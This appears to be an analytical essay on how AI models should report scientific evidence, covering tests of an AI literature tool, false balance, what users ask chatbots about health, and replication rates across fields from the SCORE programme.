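McGill University's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes several days of tests of an AI tool in 2025. The tester found no invented citations, and the tool recognised a famous hoax. But the tool's meter, which shows how papers divide on a question, often didn't match the text beside it. When the tester asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the text said there wasn't enough evidence in humans, while the meter showed most papers in favour. The meter also seemed to count weak studies as much as strong ones.

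The tool also gave favorable answers about implausible treatments, such as that ear acupuncture has "some health benefits", including weight loss. This treatment is based on the theory that the ear resembles an upside-down fetus, so pressing the part where the feet would be should help a sore toe. McGill University argued that the tool can't judge plausibility and doesn't search the blogs and magazines where critics of such treatments mostly write. Jia and colleagues found much the same problem in training text, where models did worst on the false claim that hardly anyone had rebutted.

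The answers also varied with the wording of the question. A question about the "benefits" of cupping produced a favorable summary, while one about the "scientific consensus" on cupping produced a more cautious one, based on different papers. When asked three times how safe acetaminophen is in pregnancy, the tool mentioned only once that the mother's illness, rather than the drug, might explain the apparent risk.

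Small samples would make a meter unstable even if every study were equally good. The free mode summarises up to ten papers. If a literature is evenly split and each search draws ten papers at random, about 34% of searches will show a split of at least 7 to 3 in one direction or the other. The tool picks papers by relevance, not at random, but a small change in wording can still change which ten it finds. The company may have fixed some of these faults since 2025, but even with a better search, a count of papers wouldn't measure their quality.

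### False balance

The main objection to reporting without a verdict is that it can make a settled question look open. Journalists call this false balance. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. Chatbots can do this too. When McGill University asked eight AI tools about the benefits of homeopathy for respiratory infections, ChatGPT let the user choose between homeopaths and the scientific consensus.

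Giving both sides equal treatment can mislead readers. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. Those who read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism. They were also more likely to think that experts were divided, which seemed to explain their uncertainty.

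Defenders of the fourth view can reply that nobody has to give each side equal space. The Spec, the IPCC and Wikipedia reject equal treatment. If the evidence was 99 to 1 and a model divided a 300-word answer in proportion, the weaker side would get three words. In practice the model would just give the answer, as someone who sides with the experts would want.

A balanced article may still mislead readers even if it states how many experts take each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave all participants a count of how many experts on a panel took each side. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts, and distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus. To avoid this effect on a settled question, a model should probably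 leave out the paired quotations as well as say how lopsided the evidence is.

### Weighting requires a judgement of reliability

Weighting by evidence is a good answer to false balance, but somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose a search for papers on a cancer drug finds eight experiments in cells or mice that showed an effect and two trials in people that showed none.

| Weight of one human trial, compared with one laboratory study | Weighted share of the evidence that favours the drug |
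|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 17% |

The papers are the same in each row, but the model would describe the evidence as mostly favourable, evenly split or mostly unfavourable depending on the row. Choosing a weight of 20 requires a view about the track record of mouse studies, meaning how often their results carry over to people.

Plausibility is even harder to report without a verdict. Suppose a well-run trial finds that ear acupuncture works, and that this result is 16 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. Someone who gave the treatment a one in a thousand chance of working before the trial should now give it 1.6%, while someone who gave it one in five should now give it 80%. A model that reports only the positive trial will mislead readers who don't know how implausible the theory is. If it tells them, it has already made much of the judgment that a verdict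 requires.

A model that follows the fourth view therefore needs the same skills as one that follows track records or weighs the evidence itself. Its advantage is that people can see more of the reasoning. Someone who learns that eight of the ten papers studied cells or mice, and that both human trials found no benefit, can check the conclusion or dispute how the evidence was weighed.

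## Whether people mostly ask AI about unsettled matters

The choice among the four views matters more if people often ask chatbots unsettled questions, such as whether magnesium helps sleep, because the views lead to different answers on these. All four lead to the same answer on settled questions, such as whether ibuprofen is an antibiotic.

The hypothesis is that the questions people ask are more often scientifically unsettled than the claims researchers publish. Because it compares two shares, it can be false even if people ask many unsettled questions. For example, a finding that half of all health questions are unsettled would support the hypothesis if 20% of published health claims were unsettled, but count against it if 60% were.

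The share of people's questions to AI that concern unsettled matters is important to developers because it affects how often a model that repeats the majority view will overstate weak evidence. The gap between that share and the share of published claims that concern unsettled matters is also important, because it affects how badly a test built from published claims will misjudge the model.

Whether people's questions to AI are less settled than published claims depends largely on which claims are counted. A journal article usually reports something new, and new findings are often uncertain. But the same article will mention dozens of settled facts in passing, such as that the heart pumps blood, and textbooks consist mostly of such facts. People's questions could easily be more settled than the main findings of new papers and less settled than the contents of a textbook.

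### Why people might favour unsettled questions, and why they might not

The argument that people mostly ask AI about unsettled matters was probably stronger a few years ago. Settled facts are easy to find elsewhere (someone who wonders whether ibuprofen is an antibiotic can read the packet), so the questions left for a chatbot may be the ones that a quick search didn't answer. But the share of ChatGPT messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% while the share about writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If people are replacing search engines with chatbots, they will ask chatbots easy questions too.

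People also have more reason to ask when their sources disagree. Someone who has read one article recommending magnesium and another dismissing it may want a third opinion, while someone who has read ten articles saying that smoking causes cancer probably doesn't. There is a little evidence that people try other sources before asking a chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, professionals or websites. It doesn't report whether those sources disagreed.

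Personal decisions often go beyond what any trial tested. The magnesium trials in older people with insomnia don't directly show whether magnesium would help a 30-year-old nurse who works nights and takes antidepressants. In GRADE's terms, the evidence is indirect for her, even where it is good for the people in the trials. But almost any personal question is unsettled by this standard, so a fair comparison would also have to test how well each published claim holds for a particular person.

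Researchers may also neglect what people want to know. The James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to list unanswered questions about treatments. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* describes an important mismatch between the research these groups want and the research scientists do. If scientists rarely study the treatments patients ask about, there will be less evidence to answer patients' questions, even if no patient picked a question because it was unsettled.

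However, much of what people type into chatbots is homework, cooking, how-to questions and requests to look something up. People mostly ask because they don't know the answer, which doesn't mean that experts don't know it. Even the Alliance's surveys, which ask people what they would like research to answer, collect some questions that research has already answered. *Research priorities in children requiring elective surgery* calls these "unrecognised knowns" and describes passing them on so that patient groups could hear the answers. Chatbot users, who haven't been asked for unanswered questions, presumably send many more that are already answered.

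Anthropic also found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic's examples of high-stakes questions include medication doses and infant care, where a pharmacist or nurse could often give a standard answer. People ask questions like these because they lack access to experts, and would ask them just as often if the experts agreed about everything.

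### What ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot users ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Aaron Chatterji and six colleagues, covers about 1.1 million conversations. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that the messages dated from May 2024 to June 2025 and that GPT-5 classified them. It labeled individual messages, using up to ten earlier ones as context, by whether they were work-related, their topic and what the user wanted.

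OpenAI's summary *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages were "Asking", meaning that the user wanted information or advice. Another 40% were "Doing", such as drafting a text, and 11% were "Expressing", which covers personal reflection and play. According to the summary, the whole analysis covered 1.5 million conversations.

By topic, 28.3% of ChatGPT messages sought practical guidance, 28.1% concerned writing and 21.3% sought information. Questions with a scientific literature behind them would mostly fall under guidance or information, which make up about half of all messages. But about a fifth of the guidance and information messages are tutoring and teaching, where most of the material is probably settled, and the rest include recipes, shopping and workout plans. The hypothesis can therefore apply to much less than half of ChatGPT's traffic. The data is at least 17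 months old, and the mix of topics was changing quickly at the time.

Anthropic's newer sample started with 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, and keeping only unique users reduced these to about 639,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked out 37,657 conversations, or about 6%, in which people asked what they personally should do. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. People therefore asked for personal guidance on health and wellness in about 1.6% of the 639,000 conversations.

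That figure would be a poor estimate of how often people ask Claude about health, because the classifier excluded requests for objective information. It would count "Should I take magnesium?" but not "Does magnesium help you sleep?" Many of the conversations it did count were about questions with no expert consensus to defer to, such as whether to take a particular job.

In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations, all about health, that people around the world had with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in January 2026. An AI model briefly summarised each conversation, removing personal details, and a classifier sorted the conversations by purpose into 12 categories that clinicians had drawn up.

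The largest category was general health information, at 40.7%. It was followed by research and academic work (11.6%), questions about symptoms (10.9%), medical paperwork (9.8%), fitness and lifestyle (9.0%) and the care of a known condition (8.0%). Within general information, the most common topic was how particular treatments, drugs or procedures work, followed by the causes and symptoms of diseases, then healthy eating, supplements and food safety.

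A general question may well have a personal reason behind it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may be taking it. Their classifier put such ambiguous questions in the general category. They also note that January may have had more fitness questions than usual because of New Year's resolutions.

None of the three studies graded questions by the strength of the evidence on them. "Does magnesium help you sleep?" and "Do vaccines cause autism?" would probably both count as Asking in the ChatGPT study and as general health information in the Copilot one. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) classifies health questions from large chatbot datasets more finely, with separate headings for treatment recommendations, causes of disease and lifestyle advice ("Will quitting salt help?"). But it also sorts questions by type,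 and the evidence on a treatment question can be excellent or nonexistent.

The type of question isn't a reliable guide to whether the science is unsettled. Questions about new symptoms often involve uncertainty, but much of it is about the patient's condition rather than the science. Doctors may know what causes a certain kind of headache, but a chatbot that can't examine the patient can't tell which kind the patient has.

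### The closest thing to a graded sample

*HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023) comes closer to the data needed to test the hypothesis. It contains 750 health questions from Medizin Transparent, a website run by the Austrian branch of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The website's staff usually start from a reader's question, but sometimes from a claim in the news. They search for systematic reviews, or for individual studies if there are no reviews, and at least two people check the quality of what they find.

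| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | 423 | 56% |
| Supported | 202 | 27% |
| Refuted | 125 | 17% |

The staff concluded, for example, that melatonin may help with jet lag and that regular vitamin C doesn't prevent colds. When they did reach a verdict, they also rated the evidence on a three-point scale based on GRADE, and they gave more low ratings than high ones. So well over half of the questions were unsettled.

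People who write to a fact-checking website are probably not typical chatbot users, though. Someone who has already found a clear answer has no need to write in, and the staff choose which questions to take up. Their strict rules for reaching a verdict also increase the share of questions labelled "not enough information". The dataset counts each question once, however many people wondered about it.

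The James Lind Alliance's partnerships also check people's questions against the evidence. *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* condensed more than a thousand survey responses into 79 questions and found 292 relevant reviews, which partly answered one question and fully answered none. *Mapping the future*, a project on rheumatoid arthritis, reduced 212 uncertainties to 36 questions, and existing reviews didn't sufficiently answer any of them. But these projects set out to collect unanswered questions, so their near-100% rates are very weak evidence of how often people ask such questions unprompted.

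*From Queries to Criteria* (2025) gave astronomers a chatbot and sorted their questions, using "Unresolved Topic" as one of the labels. But the astronomers were mainly testing the chatbot. Of the 11 interviewed, 9 had asked it about things they already knew, and some had tried to trick it. The study shows that specialists' questions can be sorted this way, but it doesn't show what ordinary users ask.

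### McNeil's argument about everyday health questions

McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that people who worry about misinformation concentrate on the wrong questions. Vaccines and fluoride get the news coverage, but most people ask AI whether magnesium will help them sleep, whether to cut out seed oils, or whether they need a probiotic after antibiotics. Most of these questions don't have decades of research behind them. People also ask them in private, so nobody else sees the answer and challenges it. McNeil founded Metafact in 2018 because people searching the web had to weigh the evidence on health questions themselves, so McNeil has a business interest in the idea that chatbots weigh it badly.

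The comparison with the famous disputes is almost certainly right, because very few health questions have been researched nearly as much as whether vaccines cause autism. But the hypothesis compares people's questions with published claims in general, and a typical published claim also has far less evidence behind it.

McNeil's main figures are about the medical literature. Of 1,567 treatments and other interventions in a random sample of Cochrane reviews, about one in ten had high-certainty evidence for the main outcome, while 58% had evidence of low or very low certainty. The Austrian team couldn't answer a similar share of reader questions, 56%, which suggests that people's questions are about as unsettled as the medical literature.

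That comparison is only rough. The Austrian team gave verdicts on some questions whose evidence Cochrane would rate as low certainty, so the true share of unsettled questions in its sample is higher than 56%. Cochrane's reviews also aren't a random sample of medical claims, since reviewers have little reason to write about a treatment that everyone already knows works. Correcting for the first problem would help the hypothesis, and correcting for the second probably would too, because it would lower the share of unsettled claims in the literature.

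McNeil also treats AI as liable to misinform people about every intervention outside the top tenth. That is too broad, because it includes the 30% of interventions with moderate-certainty evidence, for which a plain answer with a mild qualification would usually be fine.

The chatbot test that McNeil cites doesn't quite support the argument either. Researchers put 50 health questions to five free chatbots and found problems with about one in four answers on vaccines and cancer, but about two in three on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Every question had a clear answer, and the researchers worded each to push the chatbot towards a wrong one. The test suggests that models do worse in fields with patchy research, even when the question itself is settled.

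McNeil's examples fall under healthy eating, supplements and food safety, which made up 9.7% of Copilot's general health information conversations, or about 4% of all its health conversations. Meal plans and nutrition advice for particular goals add another 2% or so. Questions about how treatments, drugs and procedures work account for about 8%, and the evidence on some of those may be equally thin. Questions like the magnesium one are therefore common but not typical.

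### Questions that rest on a false assumption

The question "Why is metformin banned in the US?" rests on a false premise about a settled matter. Metformin is legal and very widely used, so a model should follow the majority view and correct the user. If many questions are like this one, people will often ask AI about settled matters that they have misunderstood.

Xiong and colleagues collected common medicine questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes, which list questions related to a search. They started from the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States and clicked through the suggestions at random, up to ten steps deep. GPT-5 classed 16.1% of the questions as resting on a false assumption. It classed another 7.5% as dangerous, such as whether humans can take a dog's trazodone (a sedative and antidepressant), and the remaining 76.4% as harmless.

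Nobody graded the harmless questions, so they could be settled or unsettled, and the 16.1% figure doesn't show which kind is more common. It does show that the asker's confusion is the main problem in a sizeable group of questions.

False assumptions also tended to follow one another. After a question with a false assumption or a dangerous intent, 32.8% of the next questions had one too, compared with 21.2% after a harmless question. Part of this must be because Google suggests questions that resemble the last one clicked. But a person who wrongly believes a drug is banned would probably also ask several questions in a row based on that belief. A study that counted every message would then give this person more weight than someone who asked once.

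Some of the labels are debatable. Xiong and colleagues treated "Can I take 2 ibuprofen 400 mg at once?" as dangerous because 800 mg is above the usual dose for people treating themselves. But doctors do prescribe 800 mg, so whether the question is dangerous depends on who is asking. Other questions mix a false assumption with a real uncertainty. "What is the 60 second trick to lower blood pressure?" wrongly assumes there is one recognised trick, but slow breathing can lower blood pressure slightly for a short time.

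### How wording selects the answers people see

People who are unsure about the same thing can ask different questions about it. One person asks about the health benefits of caffeine and another about its risks, and each gets a different part of the same literature. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied this in 21 experiments with 9,906 participants.

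In the first, 768 people stated their beliefs about six topics and then wrote a Google search for each. An assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study rated whether each search leaned one way. That was true of 34% of searches about the economic effects of the coronavirus, 25% about caffeine and 9% about crime rates. Searches tended to lean slightly towards what people already believed. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs explained at most 6% of the variation in wording. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8% of these people said they were trying to confirm a belief.

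The wording of a search had a much larger effect on what people believed afterwards. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". After reading the Google results, the two groups' beliefs differed by 1.39 standard deviations on nuclear energy, 1.08 on caffeine and 0.29 on crime rates. In another experiment, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

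Chatbots produced the effect too. When 774 people read answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to questions that leaned one way or the other, their beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers mentioned the other side. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky explained that ChatGPT tended to answer the question in several detailed paragraphs and then add a caveat, which wasn't enough to offset them. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, and newer models may handle leading questions better. But Jia and colleagues found a similar problem in later models, which supported disputed medical claims more often when the question assumed they were true.

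Asking people to make a second search didn't help. Asking them beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Changing the answer worked better. The researchers built one chatbot that gave the most relevant answer and another that covered several perspectives at the same length. People who used the broader one were more optimistic afterward about how mental abilities change with age, though not necessarily more accurate, and found it just as useful. Microsoft's search engine Bing sometimes broadened queries automatically. It rewrote "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" as a question about risks and benefits, and Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the effect disappeared on the topics where it did so.

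Narrow wording misleads people most when there is plenty of material on both sides. A search for the benefits of smoking still turns up mostly warnings, but a search for the benefits of magnesium turns up a list of benefits. An unsettled question can therefore look settled to the person who asked it, and two people who worded it differently may come away sure of opposite answers. Narrow wording also makes unsettled questions harder to count, because anyone sorting messages by their wording would probably file "benefits of magnesium" as a simple request for information.

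### How to measure the effect

A direct test would take a random sample of real questions and a random sample of published claims, and have experts grade the evidence for both without knowing which was which.

The questions should come from several chatbots, with one conversation per user, so that a few heavy users or one long chain of confused questions can't dominate. Researchers would first drop everything that no research could answer, such as requests to rewrite an email, and report how much they dropped. The main difficulty is privacy. Microsoft's method of using AI summaries protects users but could remove the questions' original wording. Anthropic can read conversations people share through its feedback button, but those people may not be typical. Paying a random group of users for permission to read their questions would probably work better.

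There should be two samples of published claims, one of the main findings of randomly chosen papers and one of statements that textbooks and review articles present as known. The hypothesis may well be true of only one sample.

Someone would then rewrite every item as a claim in the same form. For example, "will magnesium help me sleep??" might become "Magnesium supplements help adults with insomnia fall asleep faster", which a grader couldn't tell from a claim in a paper. Questions with false assumptions need a separate label, so that "Why is metformin banned?" doesn't count as unsettled. For personal questions, graders could rate both the general claim and how well it applies to the person asking.

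Two experts in the subject would grade each item independently, and a third would settle disagreements. GRADE works for treatments, and something like the IPCC's separate ratings for evidence and agreement could cover other subjects. An item should count as unsettled if the evidence can't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The James Lind Alliance relies partly on whether the confidence interval in a review includes "no effect". By that criterion, whether MMR causes autism would look uncertain, because the interval in the Danish study included "no effect".

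An odds ratio would express the result. If 40% of questions and 25% of claims were unsettled, the ratio would be (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.25/0.75) = 2, meaning that each unsettled claim would attract twice as many questions as each settled one. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 claims, the margin of error on the difference between the two shares would be at most about 4.4 percentage points. If the two experts each spent half an hour on every item, they would need 2,000 hours in total, or about one person's working year.

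It would also be important to compare questions and claims within the same subject. In this invented example, people ask about nutrition much more than about chemistry, but within each subject they have no preference for unsettled claims:

| | Share of claims that are unsettled | Share of the literature | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Chemistry | 10% | 50% | 20% |
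| Both subjects together | | 35% unsettled | 50% unsettled |

The hypothesis is true here, but only because of which subjects people ask about. A model could therefore correct for it using each field's track record alone. If people also tended to ask about the unsettled claims within nutrition, the field's average track record would overstate how reliable those claims are, and the model would have to judge the evidence for each one.

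If a model's grades closely matched the experts' on these items, a company could use the model to grade millions more conversations without anyone reading them, much as Microsoft and Anthropic already use models to sort conversations by topic. The experts would have to grade the items first, because a model that overstates weak evidence would also class too many questions as settled.

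## How much replication rates differ between fields

Using a field's track record to decide how far to trust its majority only works if track records differ clearly between fields. Researchers have now measured replication rates in enough fields to check this roughly. The broadest evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. One of its studies, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), retested 274 claims from 164 papers in six disciplines. About half of the claims held up, and the differences between disciplines were small enough to be due to chance.

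### How SCORE chose and tested claims

The researchers started with a random sample of 3,900 papers that 62 journals published between 2009 and 2018. They took only papers with a positive result, meaning an effect or a relationship, usually with a p-value below 0.05. They then made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication and looked for teams with the right expertise. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, from 54 journals.

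The sample was no longer random once replications depended on teams taking papers on. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the papers whose replications were finished. In the first group of 600 papers, 380 never found a team. Tyner and colleagues later judged that nearly half of those 380 would have been feasible with more people. Many of the rest needed groups that are hard to reach, such as prisoners, or more years of data than yet existed. Nobody knows whether studies that are easy to repeat hold up more or less often than those that are hard to repeat.

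Each team wrote its plan in advance, and independent reviewers checked it, along with one of the original authors if any agreed. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they used existing data that the original authors hadn't analysed. For example, one paper had found a link between partner violence and mental health among women in Paraguay, and the team retesting it found a similar link in data from Nicaragua.

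The typical replication had 545 participants, while the typical original had 206, and it had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. Even so, only 49.3% of papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). This figure gives every paper equal weight, so each claim from a paper with three claims counts as a third. Counting every claim equally gives 55.1%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

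For about 10% of papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction. If the effects were all zero, chance would produce such results only about 2.5% of the time. So some of the original studies probably got the direction wrong, or the effect reverses in other settings.

### How the success rate depends on the criterion

Tyner and colleagues also judged the replications by 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Five of the 13 show why:

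| Criterion | Papers that passed |
|---|---|
| The original and new data together show a significant effect | 75% |
| The new data don't rule out an effect that the original study had a one in three chance of detecting | 69% |
| The new result is significant and in the same direction | 49% |
| The new estimate falls inside the original study's 95% confidence interval | 39% |
| The original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 29% |

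Combining the data is a lenient criterion, because a paper could enter the sample only if its original result was positive. The criterion in the last row is strict, because large replications have narrow intervals and an effect larger than the original can also count as a failure. Not every criterion applied to every study, but this explains little of the spread, since the rates still ranged from 27% to 75% on the 120 claims to which all 13 applied.

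Tyner and colleagues say researchers haven't accepted any single criterion as the best. Lakens (2026) argues in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* that only one of the 13 is coherent. Until researchers agree on a criterion, a statement such as "half of psychology fails to replicate" means little without the criterion used, and projects that used different criteria are hard to compare.

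### The rates by discipline

The rates below use the most common criterion, a significant result in the same direction.

| Discipline | Papers | Replicated, by paper | Claims | Replicated, by claim | Median correlation, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 24 | 42.5% | 38 | 47% | 0.28, 0.13 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 36 | 47% | 0.24, 0.10 |
| Psychology and health | 58 | 49.0% | 94 | 54% | 0.29, 0.11 |
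| Sociology and criminology | 18 | 51.1% | 33 | 45% | 0.10, 0.03 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 45 | 67% | 0.16, 0.05 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 28 | 71% | 0.15, 0.11 |

(The correlations are by paper.) A test for differences between the six rates by paper gave P = 0.76, meaning that if all six disciplines had the same underlying rate, chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in four. The same test by claim gave P = 0.13, also well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

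The samples are too small to tell whether the disciplines are equally reliable. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) puts the replication rate between 32% and 86% for education and between 28% and 64% for economics. Even for business and psychology, which have the most papers, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 21 percentage points.

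The ranking also depends on whether papers or claims are counted. Sociology is slightly above average by paper but last by claim. Teams could not test every discipline in the same way. In education, 92% of the replications used existing data, typically on thousands of students, while in psychology 81% collected new data, typically from a few hundred people. By one calculation in the supplement to Tyner and colleagues, the typical education replication had a 99.5% chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as the original, compared with 63.5% in sociology. Education may have come first partly because its replications were better at detecting small effects.

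A model predicting whether a new finding will replicate would do better to start from the overall rate of 49% and adjust only slightly for the field. If the overall rate counts as much as 50 earlier papers, the estimates are 52% for education and 47% for economics, compared with 63% and 43% in the table. Giving the overall rate this much weight makes sense when the observed differences between fields are no larger than chance would produce.

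The social sciences rank differently on reproducibility, which SCORE measured separately from replication. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the published result. Abatayo and colleagues found that education had the highest replication rate and the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%). Part of the reason is that economists share their data more often, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), from the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated much of SCORE.

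### Earlier projects, and two in health and biomedicine

SCORE followed more than a decade of smaller projects, most of which covered a single field:

| Project | What researchers retested | Replicated | Size of new effects, compared with the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies from three journals | 36% | about half |
| Laboratory economics, 2016 | 18 experiments from two journals | 61% | about two thirds |
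| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 social science experiments | 62% | about half |
| Preclinical cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive effects from 23 papers | 40% | about 15% |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 47 laboratory experiments | 15% to 45% | about 60% |
| Health behaviour, 2026 | 41 claims | 46% | |

The psychology project drew on studies from 2008. Behavioral Scientist's *Psychology’s Largest Replication Effort Reveals Low Rates of Reproducibility* reported that about 50% of the cognitive psychology studies replicated, compared with about 25% in social psychology. That gap is larger than the one between the highest and lowest rates among SCORE's six disciplines. SCORE's figure for psychology is 13 percentage points higher than the 2015 figure, which may reflect different journals and years as much as any improvement.

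Camerer and colleagues led both the economics project and the one on *Nature* and *Science*. In the second, because the original studies might have overestimated their effects, they collected more data whenever a first replication failed, until they had a good chance of detecting an effect half the original size. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reports that 8 of the 21 experiments still failed to replicate.

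Preclinical cancer biology studies cancer in cells and animals. Errington and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the original papers left out many details of the methods. They counted an effect as replicated if it passed at least three of five criteria, so their 40% replication rate isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

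The Brazilian project chose experiments by method instead of by topic. Its laboratories repeated published Brazilian experiments that used one of three common techniques: a test of whether cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The replication rate again spans a range, 15% to 45%, because the project used several criteria for success.

The health project is probably the closest to what people ask chatbots about. The Center for Open Science (2025) launched it in April 2025 as the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Its 46% replication rate comes from only 41 claims, those used in a 2026 forecasting contest, so the true rate for similar claims could plausibly be between 32% and 61%.

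Apart from the lowest Brazilian figures, the rates mostly lie between 35% and 62%, although the subjects range from mouse tumours to bargaining games. One likely reason for this similarity is that journals in all these fields prefer significant results. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of all the claims they could extract from 200 social science papers were significant. If journals in every field filter results this way, they will all tend to publish exaggerated effects.

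### Why the two economics figures differ

In 2016, economics looked more reliable than psychology, because 61% of economics experiments had replicated, compared with 36% of psychology studies. In SCORE, economics had the lowest replication rate of any field, at 42.5%. A model that relied on the 2016 figure would have overestimated how many of SCORE's economics papers would replicate.

The 19-point gap could be due entirely to chance, since its margin of error is about 30 points with 18 experiments in one project and 24 papers in the other.

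The projects also tested different kinds of economics. Camerer and colleagues repeated only laboratory experiments, in which people make choices for real money under rules that another laboratory can copy. SCORE included finance and studies of wages and share prices, and over half of its economics replications used existing data. Unlike the rules of an experiment, the relationship between wages and firm size can differ between countries and decades.

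Two of SCORE's economics claims illustrate the range. In a 2012 experiment on fairness, the original correlation was 0.65, and two teams using different protocols found 0.67 and 0.63. For a 2009 claim in labour economics, the original correlation was 0.04, and two teams with more than 200,000 observations each found almost exactly zero. Knowing only that both claims came from economics couldn't have helped anyone tell them apart.

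### What a failed replication shows

Tyner and colleagues warn that a single failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was wrong. The new study may have missed a real effect by chance, contained an error, or differed from the original in a way that mattered. In their example, someone repeating a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its subject has to decide whether to ask about Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The wrong choice could make a true claim look false.

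Chance alone can strongly affect the result of a replication. Four teams used the same protocol to retest a 2014 claim in environmental psychology. Two found correlations of 0.34, and the other two found nonsignificant correlations of 0.05 and 0.14. The combined estimate was 0.17, which was significant but only about a third of the original 0.48. If either of the last two teams had been the only one to retest the claim, SCORE would have recorded a failure.

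How much a failed replication should lower confidence in a claim depends on how large the effect would be if it were real. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a replication has the typical 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. If a real effect would be that large, a failure lowers the probability that the claim is true to less than 1%. If it would be 40% of the original size, as the fall in the median from 0.25 to 0.10 suggests, the replication would detect it only about 45% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability only to 36%.

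For the same reason, a replication rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the claims are false. If every claim were true but every effect were 40% of its published size, about 45% of these replications would succeed. If half the claims were false and the rest were true at full size, about 51% would. The real literature is probably a mixture. When a model describes a finding from one of these fields, it has better grounds for saying that the effect is probably overstated than that it probably doesn't exist.

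A successful replication can also mislead, because the new study may share the original's flaws. For example, the link between coffee and lung cancer would keep replicating if none of the studies adjusted for smoking.

### Claims that the rates leave out

SCORE excluded claims that something has no effect, so its replication rates don't apply to the claim that vaccines do not cause autism. The cancer project did include some null results, and 12 of 15 replicated, compared with 39 of 97 positive results. Fifteen is a small sample, but one would expect null results to replicate more often if journals mainly filter out null results.

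The rates also leave out most of what a field's experts take for granted. SCORE's researchers usually picked one finding from each paper, and many of those findings were new when the paper came out. Psychologists have shown many times that people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions, and a sample of recent papers will rarely include a claim like that. The 49% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the majority of psychologists is right. (The next section covers what happens when many studies, reviews and guidelines agree.)

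The figures may also be out of date. SCORE's sample ends in 2018. Many journals have since started to require authors to share their data and code, and the Center for Open Science suggests that newer papers might do better.

Physics and chemistry have no comparable project, so their replication rates can't be compared with psychology's. They may well be more reliable. Particle physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012 after two separate experiments had found it, so the result had in effect been replicated before it was announced. But that is one famous result, and a random sample of chemistry papers could contain many findings that nobody has tried to repeat. If a model treats chemistry as more reliable than nutrition, the ranking rests on a reasonable guess about how chemists work, not on measured replication rates.

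### Field compared with other reference classes

The Brier score is one way to compare reference classes. A forecaster who gave every SCORE paper the overall rate of 49% would score 0.250. Using each discipline's rate from the table instead would improve the score only to 0.248. Sorting the papers into six groups at random would usually appear to improve it by more than that, about 0.008, because each group's rate would fit its own papers partly by luck.

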